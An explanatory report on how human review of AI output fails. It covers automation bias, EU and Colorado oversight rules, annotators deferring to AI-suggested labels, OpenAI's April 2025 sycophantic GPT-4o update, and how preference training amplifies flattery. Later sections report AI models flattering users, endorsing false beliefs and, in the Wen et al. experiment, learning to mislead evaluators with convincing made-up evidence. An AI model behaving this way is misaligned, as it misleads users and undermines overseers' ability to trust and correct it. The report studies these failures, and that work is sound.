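The grading experiment counts against this reply, though. The teachers had the relevant information on the screen, complete freedom to change the grade and nothing to fear, and nothing suggests that they were short of time. They still removed only about half of the error. Good conditions are probably necessary, but they are not always enough, so Green's demand for evidence remains reasonable.

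### What European law asks of overseers

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, which include many that schools, employers and public authorities use to make decisions about people. Article 14 is unusual in naming automation bias. Providers (the companies that develop the systems) must make overseers aware of this bias and design the systems so that overseers can interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. For some uses of remote biometric identification, at least two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

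Article 26 requires deployers, the organisations that use the systems, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. Neither article sets a minimum share of errors that overseers must catch. An agency could train its officials and warn them about automation bias without ever finding out whether they catch errors.

These duties don't apply yet. Amendments in 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems in listed areas such as education and employment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that other EU safety laws regulate (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

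### Colorado's presumption that a score had influence

Colorado's Automated Decision-Making Technology Act, which replaced a broader 2024 AI law, covers tools that "materially influence" important decisions in areas such as hiring, lending, housing and education. It has no general exception for decisions that a person reviews, according to Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *Colorado's Updated AI Law* (2026).

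The state's Department of Law adopted detailed rules on 19 November 2026. *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026) quotes the central one, which applies when a company reviews a tool's rank, score, classification or recommendation about a person before or during a decision. The rule presumes that this output materially influenced the decision unless the company proves otherwise.

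To rebut the presumption, a company can present evidence that the person who decided

- independently reviewed or analysed substantial information other than the tool's output,
- had the time reasonably necessary to do so,
- had the authority to carry out their own review, and
- had enough expertise in the subject.

Evidence that the company's decision was inconsistent with the output also counts. Disagreement had a larger role in an earlier draft from October, because its presumption applied only if the decision matched the output the decision maker had seen, according to Jackson Lewis' *Colorado's AI Rules Come Into Focus* (2026).

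In a hiring example from the adopted rules, a manager looks at work samples, interviews every candidate and also sees each candidate's AI score. The presumption applies, but the manager can probably rebut it with evidence of the review. A manager who only hires the top name on a ranked list cannot rebut the presumption.

A company therefore has to document three of the conditions in the reply to Green, but protection from blame is not among them. The larger weakness is that the score may still influence a documented review. The Greek teachers could have proved that they had looked at all five answers, but their grades apparently still shifted towards the suggested one. The score may also influence the hiring manager who reads every work sample.

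A company could avoid much of this uncertainty by having managers record a decision before they see the score. The presumption would then seem not to apply, provided they don't reconsider afterwards, and the company would have a record of every case where its managers and the tool disagreed.

A successful rebuttal takes the decision outside the Act, so a rejected applicant loses the rights the Act grants. If the Act does apply, the company has 30 days to explain the tool's role in the rejection. The applicant can ask for a human review, which the company must complete within 45 days. Duane Morris' *Colorado’s Proposed Rules Require Meaningful Human Review And Reconsideration Of Employment Decisions* (2026) notes that the reviewer must have the authority to approve, modify or override the decision. According to Staney, the rules forbid AI assistance in this review.

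This second review is better protected against deference than an ordinary sign-off, because a particular person has complained and the reviewer must work without AI. But companies only have to offer it where it is commercially reasonable. National Law Review's *Colorado Adopts AI Rules Covering Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026) lists the cost of the review, the availability of qualified staff and the harm to the consumer among the factors that count. A company that refuses must support its refusal with specific evidence.

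The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but enforcement may come later. The AI company xAI has challenged it in court, and Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026) explains that the state's attorney general can't enforce it until 14 days after the court rules on xAI's motion. The Act would do little about systems like the Polish one. Mondaq's *Colorado’s Interim Draft ADMT Rules* (2026) reports that the Department of Law, in a letter with the October draft, said the Act doesn't apply to state and local governments, though it encouraged them to comply voluntarily.

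### Whether an objection has to reach the developer

Neither law appears to require that a reviewer's ordinary objections reach the people who could fix the system, though the EU's comes closer. Article 26 requires deployers to monitor high-risk systems and, "where relevant", to inform the provider. They must also report serious incidents and warn the provider if they have reason to think the system poses a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. Providers have to collect and analyse data on how their systems perform in use. A school that noticed a pattern of unfair grades might have to report it, but a teacher who raises one grade from 5 to 8 would not normally trigger any of these duties.

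In Colorado, information mainly goes from developers to deployers. Mondaq lists developers' main duties as documentation, update notices, monitoring instructions and records. Its list of deployers' duties includes notices, explanations, records, human review and a way to correct personal data, but not reporting overrides to the developer. Correcting the data may change the result for one applicant, but a tool that gives too much weight to employment gaps will still do so for the next applicant.

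The records that companies keep to rebut the presumption could still become useful feedback. They would show what the tool recommended, what the reviewer looked at and where the reviewer disagreed with the recommendation. A company could agree by contract to share them with the developer, without the applicants' names.

Reviews requested by applicants would, on their own, give a distorted picture of the system's errors, because rejected applicants ask for a second look while those scored too generously have no reason to complain. A developer who trained the system only on successful appeals would make it more lenient, even if most of its mistakes were already in applicants' favour.

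## Annotators correcting AI-suggested labels

Annotators label texts, images or documents, and developers use the labels to train AI systems and measure their accuracy. Many annotators now work by pre-annotation, also called pre-labelling, in which an AI proposes a label and a person confirms or corrects it. These corrections normally reach the developer, who is paying for the annotators' judgments, whereas a teacher's change to an AI-suggested grade may never reach the AI's developer.

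When an annotator accepts a wrong label suggested by an AI, the mistake enters the dataset as a correct answer approved by a person.

### Checking emissions figures

*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) reports the experiment on suggested annotations that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites. The researchers recruited 2,784 people through Prolific, a website for paid online tasks, and showed each person ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. Each table came with a claim such as "The 2020 Scope 3 emissions are 533, according to the AI", which participants marked as correct or incorrect. Scope 1 covers a company's direct emissions, Scope 2 covers emissions from the energy it buys, and Scope 3 covers other emissions along its value chain. Every screen repeated the rules for which values counted.

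The researchers wrote the suggestions by hand, copying the kinds of mistakes language models had made on such tables. Experts had already established the right values.

The researchers randomly varied three parts of the task:

- Some participants who marked a value as incorrect also had to type in the right one, while others only had to mark it.
- The first three suggestions were either all right or all wrong.
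- Half of the participants heard that the most accurate 10% would receive a bonus of £0.75, on top of the £1.95 they got for the task.

Only the other seven tables counted towards the results. Four of them came with a wrong suggestion and three with a right one. No group worked without suggestions, so the experiment can't show how many mistakes people would have made if they had looked up the values themselves.

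### What an extra step changed

Participants who had to type in the right value made fewer corrections than those who only had to mark errors. They accepted more wrong suggestions but rejected fewer right ones, and they judged 68% of the suggestions correctly, compared with 66% for the other group. That difference disappeared when the researchers adjusted for participants' characteristics, so the extra step had little effect on accuracy.

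The fall in false alarms is better established than the rise in missed errors. Beck's doctoral thesis, *Improving Annotation Quality* (2025), gives detailed results from an earlier version of the analysis. Among participants who had no bonus and saw correct suggestions at the start, the extra step lowered the odds of rejecting a correct value by about 21%. It raised the odds of accepting a wrong value by about 11%, but the 95% interval runs from an 8% decrease to a 34% increase.

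Some participants may have accepted a value they doubted because correcting it meant more typing. But having to supply a better value also tests the doubt, since someone who goes back to the table and arrives at the AI's number again has good reason to drop the objection. The experiment can't separate these two effects.

The accuracy of the first three suggestions made no clear difference to how people judged the other seven. Beck and colleagues suggest that participants either already had firm opinions about AI or judged each table separately. The bonus also didn't help, perhaps because it was small and only one person in ten could win it.

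### Which mistakes got through

Participants caught some kinds of mistakes much more often than others.

| Mistake in the suggestion | Share that participants caught |
|---|---|
| Misspelt number, such as a confused digit | 82% |
| Value from the wrong year or scope | about 77% |
| Value that broke the rules for what counts | 31% |

Participants could catch the first two kinds of error just by comparing the suggestion with the correct cell of the table, but the third kind required them to understand the rules. They had similar trouble with a table from BlackBerry, where the suggestion was correct but looked wrong to anyone who didn't know that there are two accepted ways to calculate Scope 2 emissions. Only 21% of participants accepted the suggestion. This table probably accounts for most of the correct values that participants rejected.

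Review therefore changes the mix of errors in a dataset as well as their number. Suppose an AI makes 100 mistakes, of which 40 are misspelt numbers, 40 are values from the wrong cell and 20 break the rules. At the catch rates in the table, about 30 mistakes remain after review and 14 of those break the rules, so the share of rule-breaking mistakes rises from a fifth to almost half. Beck and colleagues warn that this could favour companies that report their emissions unclearly, because annotators are less likely to notice when the AI has misread their reports.

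### How review errors distort the data

Let e be the AI's error rate, u the undercorrection rate (the share of wrong suggestions that annotators accept) and o the overcorrection rate (the share of right suggestions that they change). If annotators who catch an error always replace it with the right label, then

share of wrong labels = e × u + (1 − e) × o

A developer who tests the AI against these labels counts it as right wherever the annotator accepted its suggestion:

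apparent accuracy = (1 − e) × (1 − o) + e × u

The table shows 1,000 labels suggested by an AI that is wrong 20% of the time and reviewed by annotators who accept 40% of its wrong suggestions and change 5% of its right ones. These rates are invented.

| | Annotator accepts | Annotator changes |
|---|---|---|
| AI right (800) | 760 right labels | 40 wrong labels |
| AI wrong (200) | 80 wrong labels | 120 right labels |

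Review reduces the number of wrong labels from 200 to 120 (12%). But annotators accepted 840 suggestions, so the AI appears 84% accurate when it is 80% accurate.

Both kinds of review error add wrong labels to the dataset, but their effects on the AI's score partly cancel out, so a plausible score doesn't show that the labels are good. If annotators had changed 10% of the right suggestions instead of 5%, the AI would have scored 80%, its true accuracy, even though 16% of the labels would have been wrong.

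Real annotators also get some corrections wrong. If a tenth of the 120 corrections were mistaken, 13.2% of the labels would be wrong, but the AI's apparent accuracy would stay the same.

With a better AI, the same annotators could introduce more errors than they correct. If only 5% of the suggestions were wrong, then at these rates they would leave 6.75% of the labels wrong, and the developer would do better to skip the review. The prevalence effect, which Caplin, Duhaime and colleagues (2026) study in annotation, might also make annotators miss a larger share of the errors when errors are rarer.

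The formulas also show the possible effects of an extra step like the one in Beck and colleagues' experiment. This comparison again uses invented rates and an AI that is wrong 20% of the time, and it assumes that the extra step makes annotators object less often to both right and wrong suggestions.

| | u | o | Wrong labels | Apparent accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators only mark errors | 35% | 8% | 13.4% | 80.6% |
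| Annotators must supply the right value | 40% | 5% | 12.0% | 84.0% |

The extra step produces more accurate labels, but annotators report 120 of the AI's errors instead of 130, which makes the AI look more accurate. A developer might therefore prefer to include the step when collecting training data and leave it out when trying to learn where the AI fails.

An inflated score matters most when a developer compares models. Suppose there are two possible labels, and a second model is also 80% accurate but makes mistakes unrelated to those of the first model and the annotators. It would score about 73% against the labels from the first example. The first model would appear 11 points better only because annotators had started from its suggestions.

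Beck and colleagues cite research in which errors in pre-annotated data were more systematic than the errors people make unaided. Scattered mistakes partly average out over a large dataset, but a model trained on the labels can learn a consistent mistake as though it were a rule. The same can happen in preference training when annotators accept incorrect ratings suggested by an AI.

### Suggestions where there is no single right answer

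Many labels depend on judgement, such as whether a comment is offensive or what a speaker's main concern is. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) tested how AI suggestions affect such labels. Online workers read 200 quotes from group conversations in New York about COVID-19 and vaccines, and chose from 20 labels for themes such as "Not wanting to get the virus". Five workers labelled each quote, and a label usually counted if at least three of them chose it.

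One group of annotators saw no suggestions. The other groups saw labels from GPT-4, either as plain text, as text that named AI as the source, or already highlighted on the form.

| | No suggestions | With GPT-4's suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Share of GPT-4's labels that at least three of five people also chose | 40% | 81–87% |
| Share that all five chose | 8% | 28–38% |
| GPT-4's score against the people's labels | 0.47 | 0.79 |

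The last row gives an average F1 score, which runs from zero to one and falls when the model suggests labels that people didn't choose or misses labels that they did. GPT-4's labels were the same in both columns, and its score rose because people had changed their labels to match.

The suggestions didn't save time. People took 54 seconds per quote without suggestions and between 66 and 79 seconds with GPT-4's, although those given suggestions also had to rate how helpful the suggestions were. People given suggestions felt that they understood the task better.

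The changed labels could also affect what a health department learned from the conversations. Annotators working alone found "Basing decisions on data" in four quotes, which made it the least common personal motive for getting vaccinated. Annotators who saw GPT-4's suggestions in plain text found it in 19, which tied it for second most common.

GPT-4 may have been right about some of those quotes. Someone choosing from 20 labels can easily overlook one, and a suggestion can remind them of it. *WhoSaidIt*, a project described below, found that a language model sometimes identified labels that people had missed.

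But better labels can't explain the whole shift. Schroeder and colleagues repeated the experiment with suggestions from another model, Llama 3.1, and Llama's score rose from 0.44 to 0.79. The two models disagreed on many quotes, with Llama's labels scoring only 0.62 against GPT-4's, yet each group of annotators moved towards the model whose suggestions it saw.

The annotators were online workers without special knowledge of the communities in the conversations. Experts might resist the suggestions more, but the researchers did not test this.

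### Why agreement is weak evidence of quality

Where nobody knows the right label, researchers often judge a dataset by how much its annotators agree. The usual measures subtract the agreement that would occur by chance. One of the most common is Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of one means perfect agreement, and zero means no more agreement than expected by chance. Agreement is good evidence that a label is correct when annotators work independently, because two people are unlikely to make the same mistake repeatedly. If both have seen the same suggestion, they may agree only because both accepted it.

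In an invented example, two annotators choose between two equally common labels, and each is right 70% of the time when working alone. When the AI suggests a label, each accepts it without checking in 60% of cases and judges independently in the rest.

| | Each annotator's accuracy | Agreement | κ |
|---|---|---|---|
| No suggestions | 70% | 58% | 0.16 |
| Suggestions that are right 70% of the time | 70% | 73% | 0.46 |
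| Suggestions that are right 50% of the time | 58% | 69% | 0.39 |

In the second row, agreement rises a lot while accuracy stays the same. In the third, the AI's suggestions are guesses and make the annotators much less accurate, yet the annotators still agree more than without them. Adding annotators who see the same suggestions doesn't solve the problem. The estimate of missed errors based on two reviewers' findings fails for the same reason.

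Suggestions don't always raise agreement. *More Than Sum of Its Parts* (2026), a study of hate speech detection, usually gave its annotators hints from a model. To check for bias, the researchers had the same annotators label 500 new examples without hints. Kappa was 0.57 without hints and 0.59 with them, and the researchers concluded that the hints had negligible influence. This result counts against heavy deference, which should have raised agreement, as it does in the invented example. But the two figures come from different sets of examples, and kappa doesn't show whether the labels moved towards the model's. A comparison like Schroeder and colleagues' would have tested that directly.

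Even a comparison with a consensus can be too lenient if the suggestions influenced the consensus. Gutiérrez, Gutiérrez-García and colleagues (2025), in *An Evaluation of Hybrid Annotation Workflows on High-Ambiguity Spatiotemporal Video Footage*, had 18 volunteers divide videos into segments and mark abnormal events such as crimes and accidents. Suggestions cut the time by 35% for 13 of the 18. The researchers warn that labels can drift towards a model's tendencies even as agreement rises. But they built their reference answer for each video from six people's labels, and three of those people had seen the suggestions, so it will tend to favour labels made with suggestions.

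### Labelling a sample blind

The most direct check is to have people label a random sample without seeing the AI's suggestions. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) used this method to check a language model that graded other models' answers. Four people labelled 48 answers. After the researchers excluded incomplete answers and ties, 35 remained, and the model agreed with the majority of annotators on 29 of them. In almost all the other cases, the model had marked an answer incorrect when the annotators considered it correct. Six disagreements are very few, but annotators who saw the verdicts first and went along with them could easily miss a one-sided error like this.

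Blind labels contain mistakes too. Suppose there are two possible labels, and a blind annotator is right 90% of the time and makes mistakes unrelated to the AI's. The AI in the example, which is really 80% accurate, would then appear 74% accurate. It appeared 84% accurate when annotators reviewed its suggestions. A developer with both figures would at least know that one was misleading, and could have several people label each item to make the blind figure more accurate.

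The sample also has to be fairly large. With 500 blind labels, the 95% margin on an accuracy of 80% is about 3.5 points either way, barely enough to tell 80% from 84%. With 2,000, it is about 1.8 points. People without suggestions in Schroeder and colleagues' experiment averaged 54 seconds per label, and at that rate one person would need 30 hours to produce 2,000 labels.

A project with enough resources can withhold suggestions at first for every label. *WhoSaidIt* (2026), which labelled what texts in several languages reveal about their speakers, showed annotators the model's labels only after they had made their own judgement. An expert then reviewed the disagreements. This catches omissions by both the annotators and the model. For example, the model's labels identified a vegetarian speaker from an Italian remark about something not looking vegetarian, a clue the annotators had overlooked.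 Answering first did not help physicians catch a failing AI's mistakes, but in annotation the developer can keep the first answer, so it is useful even if the annotator later defers to the model.

Hiding the first label also makes sense when the second checker is an AI. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) reports that GPT-4.1's accuracy on one task fell from 76.3% to 68.5% when its instructions included an earlier, incorrect label. A warning prevented the drop on that task, though the researchers don't claim it would work on others.

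### Making objections cheaper

Beck and colleagues recommend having one group of annotators mark errors and another correct them, so that objecting to a label takes no more effort than accepting it. They have not tested this, but the earlier formulas can give a rough estimate of the effect. If the first group missed 35% of the errors and wrongly flagged 8% of the correct labels, it would pass on 194 of 1,000 labels. If an expert then reviewed those 194, less than a fifth of the dataset, and settled them all correctly, only the 70 missed errors would remain. The dataset would be 7% wrong instead of 13.4%.

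The second group, who correct the marked labels, is essential because making it easier to object also produces more false alarms. If these people know no more than those who marked the labels, they may invent new values for tables like BlackBerry's. Even experts cannot correct errors that nobody marks, and many of those would be errors that only an expert would recognise.

Another option is to make accepting a suggestion take as much effort as rejecting it. The emissions task could require every participant to click on the cell that contains the right value, even if they agree with the AI's answer. This should help with values from the wrong year or scope. It would probably help less with mistakes about the rules, and would use up some of the time pre-annotation is supposed to save.

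### Choosing the annotators

About 1,230 participants in the emissions experiment had answered a survey about AI and automation a week earlier. Those with more favourable views missed more errors and were less accurate overall. In Beck's thesis, people who scored at or above the survey median had about 38% higher odds of accepting a wrong value than those who scored below it. These attitudes predicted performance better than age or other demographic characteristics. Beck and colleagues point out that AI researchers who evaluate their own systems may also miss errors, since they probably think well of AI.

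A company should still hesitate to hire only sceptics, because they also rejected more correct values. This did little harm here because four of the seven suggestions were wrong. With an AI that is usually right, their false alarms could outweigh the additional errors they catch. The link between attitudes and accuracy may also have other causes, because the researchers could not assign attitudes at random. Beck and colleagues would rather measure attitudes in advance and choose a varied group.

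Testing what annotators can do seems more reliable than asking what they think of AI. In their course *Human-Centered Data Collection for Machine Learning*, Eckman, Gordon and Kreuter (2026) recommend that annotators pass a test with known answers before they start, and that organisations record how long each label takes. Timing could help identify careless work. In Beck's thesis, the fastest quarter of participants missed clearly more errors than everyone else, while the slowest quarter did no better than those in the middle.

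Almost everyone would pass a test made up of misspelt numbers. A test to find people who can correct an AI's misunderstandings should include values that break the rules and correct values that look wrong, like BlackBerry's.

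## The GPT-4o update of April 2025 and training on approval

Companies pay annotators to check labels, but developers can also train a model on ratings from ordinary users, most of whom just want an answer. In April 2025, OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, which it had trained partly on users' approval. The new version flattered users and agreed with them far too readily. OpenAI had released it despite doubts among its own testers, and withdrew it within days.

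OpenAI gave two accounts of what happened. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on 29 April, it blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published on 2 May, it gave much more detail. Willison (2025), who had found the first account thin, compared the second to a good report on a service outage.

### From the new signal to the rollback

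OpenAI updates ChatGPT's models partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The signals reflect, among other things, whether an answer is correct, safe and in line with the Model Spec, OpenAI's rules for how its models should behave. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that users give in ChatGPT. It also changed how the model used memory and added newer data.

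The new version generally did well in offline evaluations, which test a model on fixed sets of tasks without real users. OpenAI then ran an A/B test, in which a small number of users got the new version, and their reactions suggested they liked it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. None of OpenAI's pre-launch evaluations specifically measured sycophancy. The company chose to rely on the users' positive reactions over its testers' impressions.

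OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Complaints started immediately. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, reports that one user mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". By Sunday, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

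The testers had noticed a problem in the output and reported it, and the people who decided on the launch knew about it. But the testers' objection was vague and the figures were favourable.

The approval in the test and the complaints after the release can both have been sincere. OpenAI said 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. Suppose 1% of them strongly disliked the new style and everyone else liked it slightly better. In a test with 10,000 users, about 100 would dislike it, and the average rating could still rise. After the release, five million would. People may also enjoy flattery at first and then tire of it. That would fit OpenAI's admission in its first account that it had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

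In the first account, OpenAI promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction, adjust its training to discourage sycophancy and let more users test models before release. In the second, it said it would add sycophancy tests to its reviews and rely more on hands-on testing. It also promised to block a launch over problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality, even when A/B tests looked good. Under that rule, the testers' doubts could have stopped the April update.

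### What OpenAI knew and what it suspected

OpenAI knew what it had changed, what its tests had shown and why it had released the update, but it was less sure which change had made the model sycophantic. In its second account, it called its explanation an "early assessment" and said each change "may have played a part". It believed that the changes together had weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback had "likely" made the shift larger. It had seen memory worsen sycophancy in some cases but had no evidence that it did so broadly.

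Neither account describes an experiment in which OpenAI trained the same model without the thumbs signal. Such a comparison could have shown how much of the sycophancy came from users' ratings.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries, who drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, report the firmer conclusion that OpenAI's teams found they had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked. They also describe more specific criticism from testers. OpenAI wrote that nobody had explicitly flagged sycophancy in its hands-on testing, but three employees told the newspaper that Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, had created a Slack channel to discuss it. Both statements could be true if the discussion took place outside the formal review, but in that case the review left out the most useful objection.

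The rollback also didn't remove the problem entirely. OpenAI went back to a version from late March. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic, and according to the newspaper, those included the restored version.

### How preference training works

OpenAI has not published the formula that it used for thumbs ratings. The standard method of preference training uses comparisons between two answers:

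1. A model writes two answers to the same prompt, and a rater chooses the better one.
2. The developer trains a second model, the reward model, to predict raters' choices by giving every answer a score.
3. The first model writes new answers, and the reward model scores them.
4. Training makes high-scoring answers more likely, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model.

Reward models usually rely on the Bradley-Terry formula, in which the chance that raters prefer answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between their scores:

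P(A preferred to B) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If raters choose a fluent wrong answer over a correct one 55% of the time, the wrong answer must score higher by

ln(0.55 ÷ 0.45) ≈ 0.20

This gap looks harmless. But in step 4, the developer maximises

average score − penalty × distance from the original model

where the distance measures how much the probabilities of the model's answers have changed (the Kullback-Leibler divergence). Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, start from the exact solution to this problem. For two answers, it gives

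new odds = old odds × e^(score gap ÷ penalty)

With a gap of 0.20 and a penalty of 0.1, training multiplies the odds of the wrong answer by about e², or 7.4. A model that gave the wrong answer half the time before training now gives it about 88% of the time.

The table shows how much depends on the raters' preference and on how often the original model was wrong. The penalty is 0.1 throughout.

| Raters choose the wrong answer | Wrong after training, if 50% before | Wrong after training, if 10% before |
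|---|---|---|
| 45% of the time | 12% | 1.5% |
| 51% | 60% | 14% |
| 55% | 88% | 45% |
| 60% | 98% | 87% |

Training also amplifies good judgement. When raters choose the correct answer only 55% of the time, training on their choices still reduces the share of wrong answers from 50% to 12%. As with labels, a shared bias, here towards fluent or flattering answers, does more harm than random mistakes, which only bring the preference closer to 50%.

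Deference can produce such a leaning. Suppose half of the raters check the answers and choose the correct one 80% of the time, while the other half go by fluency and choose the wrong one 90% of the time. The group then chooses the wrong answer 55% of the time, and training raises its share to 88%. A modest increase in checking can reverse this effect. If 60% of the raters check, the group chooses the wrong answer 48% of the time, and training reduces its share to 31%.

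### What the example assumes

The calculation assumes that there are only two possible answers, that raters' preferences follow the Bradley-Terry formula, that the reward model learns them exactly and that training reaches the best possible solution. Real reward models learn from limited data, and developers usually stop training before it reaches that solution. The penalty's effect also depends on the scale of the scores. If a developer doubled all the scores, a penalty of 0.1 would restrain the model only half as much. So the 88% illustrates the mechanism but doesn't predict the error rate of any actual model.

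A reward model learns from many prompts at once, so it can pick up a general preference for agreement from a leaning as small as 55%, even if nobody could detect that leaning among the other differences between answers to any single prompt. Measuring a preference to within five percentage points takes almost 400 comparisons.

Real prompts also have many possible answers, and a few clear cases can outweigh many weak preferences. Suppose raters prefer the wrong answer 55% of the time in nine out of ten comparisons, but choose the correct one 95% of the time in the tenth. The average score gap is then

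(9 × 0.20 − 2.94) ÷ 10 ≈ −0.11

which favours correct answers. Under gentle training, wrong answers would become less common even though raters slightly preferred them in most comparisons. Under stronger training, a few wrong answers with exceptionally high scores can reverse this, as Shapira and colleagues also show.

The same formula shows how adding a second signal could shift a model toward flattery, as OpenAI suspected. In this invented example, the primary signal scores an honest answer 0.3 higher than a flattering one, while the thumbs signal scores the flattering one 0.5 higher. The model starts out equally likely to give either answer, the penalty is again 0.1, and the weights on the two signals add up to 100%.

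| Weight of the thumbs signal | Flattering answer's overall lead | Flattering answers after training |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | −0.30 | 5% |
| 20% | −0.14 | 20% |
| 40% | +0.02 | 55% |
| 60% | +0.18 | 86% |

At a weight of 20%, the primary signal still keeps flattery down, though less than before. At 40% it no longer does.

### Do reward models prefer agreement?

Research had linked sycophancy to human ratings before the April update. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) summarises two of the main findings. Perez and colleagues found that larger models tend to be more sycophantic. Sharma and colleagues found in existing preference data that people were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's views.

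Shapira and colleagues tested whether reward models also show this preference. They took factual questions and added a wrong suggestion from the user, such as "I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure". For each question, they had a model write 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, and scored them all with publicly available reward models. The answers that agreed with the user averaged a higher score on roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts.

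The reward models favoured the correction on most prompts, but on a large minority they would have trained a model to confirm the user's mistake. In a further test, a model wrote several answers to each prompt and the one with the highest score was kept. As the number of answers per prompt increased, the share of selected answers that were sycophantic rose on prompts where the reward favoured agreement and fell on the others. The scores therefore predicted whether sycophancy would rise or fall, although companies' private reward models may have different biases from the public ones.

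Users' thumbs ratings may be worse than annotators' choices in this respect. A user who asks about something they wrongly believe will often rate the answer by that belief, which an annotator who didn't write the prompt may not share. Shapira and colleagues therefore suspect, but have not tested, that training on ratings from the people who wrote the prompts produces more sycophancy. Ratings given directly under an answer may also be too generous if people are polite to chatbots.

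### An experiment with misleading answers

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) describes the best-known experiment on how preference training affects reviewers. The researchers trained small models on two tasks and had people judge the models' answers before and after training. In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. The 35 evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had the story in front of them and three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other task, a model wrote a program, and ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to decide whether it worked. They could run it and write their own tests.

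For the story questions, Wen and colleagues tried two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of such arguments and one on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots' answers. For programming, they used an automatic check in place of a human rater and rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests.

Evaluators approved more of the model's answers after the training, although the answers were barely more accurate. On questions that the model got wrong both before and after the training, evaluators approved a much larger share of its answers afterward.

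| Task | Wrong answers approved before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Story questions, specialised reward model | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Story questions, general reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | 29.6% | 47.9% |

In the first row, the catch rate fell from 59.0% to 34.9%, even though evaluators used the full three minutes on the story questions both times and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the original's. The trained model's answers were harder to fault. The original model's arguments sometimes started out supporting one answer and ended up supporting the other, while the trained model's were consistent and used more convincing made-up evidence. The trained model's faulty programs were also harder to read.

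### Which parts of the result survived

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll describe serious problems they found in the code behind this experiment. The training software cut the stories, which averaged about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words), to about the first 480. In an estimated 86% to 88% of cases, the model couldn't have worked out the right answer from what remained. The reward models received none of the story, so they could only score how good an argument sounded. The model could therefore usually do little except guess and argue persuasively.

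The critics corrected these problems, switched to a newer model, and repeated the training with the general reward model. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the model no longer earned higher rewards for worse answers. When they again cut the stories short and hid them from the reward model, but kept the newer model and their other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as rewards rose. The missing text therefore explains why the model learned so little, but the newer model or one of the other changes must explain why accuracy stopped falling.

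In the part of *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF* that they wrote, Wen and colleagues replied that common training software also cuts off long texts. They had deliberately withheld the story from the specialised reward model to imitate people who don't have time to check a long document. The critics point out that the original paper doesn't mention these choices and presents its set-up as ordinary practice.

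The experiment is therefore weak evidence about what happens when a company trains a model competently, but better evidence about what happens when the reward depends only on how convincing an answer sounds, which is also how a fully deferential rater judges. The critics didn't repeat the part with human evaluators, and they examined the programming task only briefly, finding that about a third of its problem descriptions had lost some text. They also accept the general claim that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people, and say this has already happened in products trained on users' ratings.

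*Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports findings consistent with the original result. Preference training increased the share of answers with a perfect satisfaction rating by 48%, to more than 80%. On the Marketplace benchmark, it also increased empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims and paltering (misleading someone with true statements).

### Good ratings for bad conversations

Sycophancy didn't end with the GPT-4o rollback. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) cites tests published in 2025 in which models complied with illogical medical requests up to 100% of the time, and other tests in which models sided with whichever side of a moral conflict the user presented. Newer models may do better.

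Users often reward this behaviour. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), people who got sycophantic replies about a conflict with someone else rated the replies as better, trusted the AI more and were more willing to use it again. They were also more convinced that they were in the right and less willing to repair the relationship. A developer who saw only the ratings would conclude that the sycophantic version had served these users better.

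Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, found a similar pattern in real use. They analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude for signs that a user might come to believe something false, hand over a moral judgement to the AI, or act against their own values. Even the most common kind of severe case occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. In a separate sample of more than 500,000 user-rated interactions, those with moderate or severe signs got a thumbs-up more often than average.

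These ratings come only from people who chose to give one, and an AI system classified the conversations. People may also give more thumbs-up for personal advice in general. But the other findings suggest why users' ratings would not reflect the harm. Some users sent romantic messages that Claude had written for them and regretted it later, possibly after they had rated the answer. Most of those who had acted on false beliefs that Claude had endorsed still held those beliefs, so they had no reason to complain.

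Systems that repeatedly ask for human input may be more exposed to the problem. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that oversight and correction are based on the assumption that human input improves a model's behaviour. If each round of input also adds pressure to agree, more oversight could make a sycophantic model worse.

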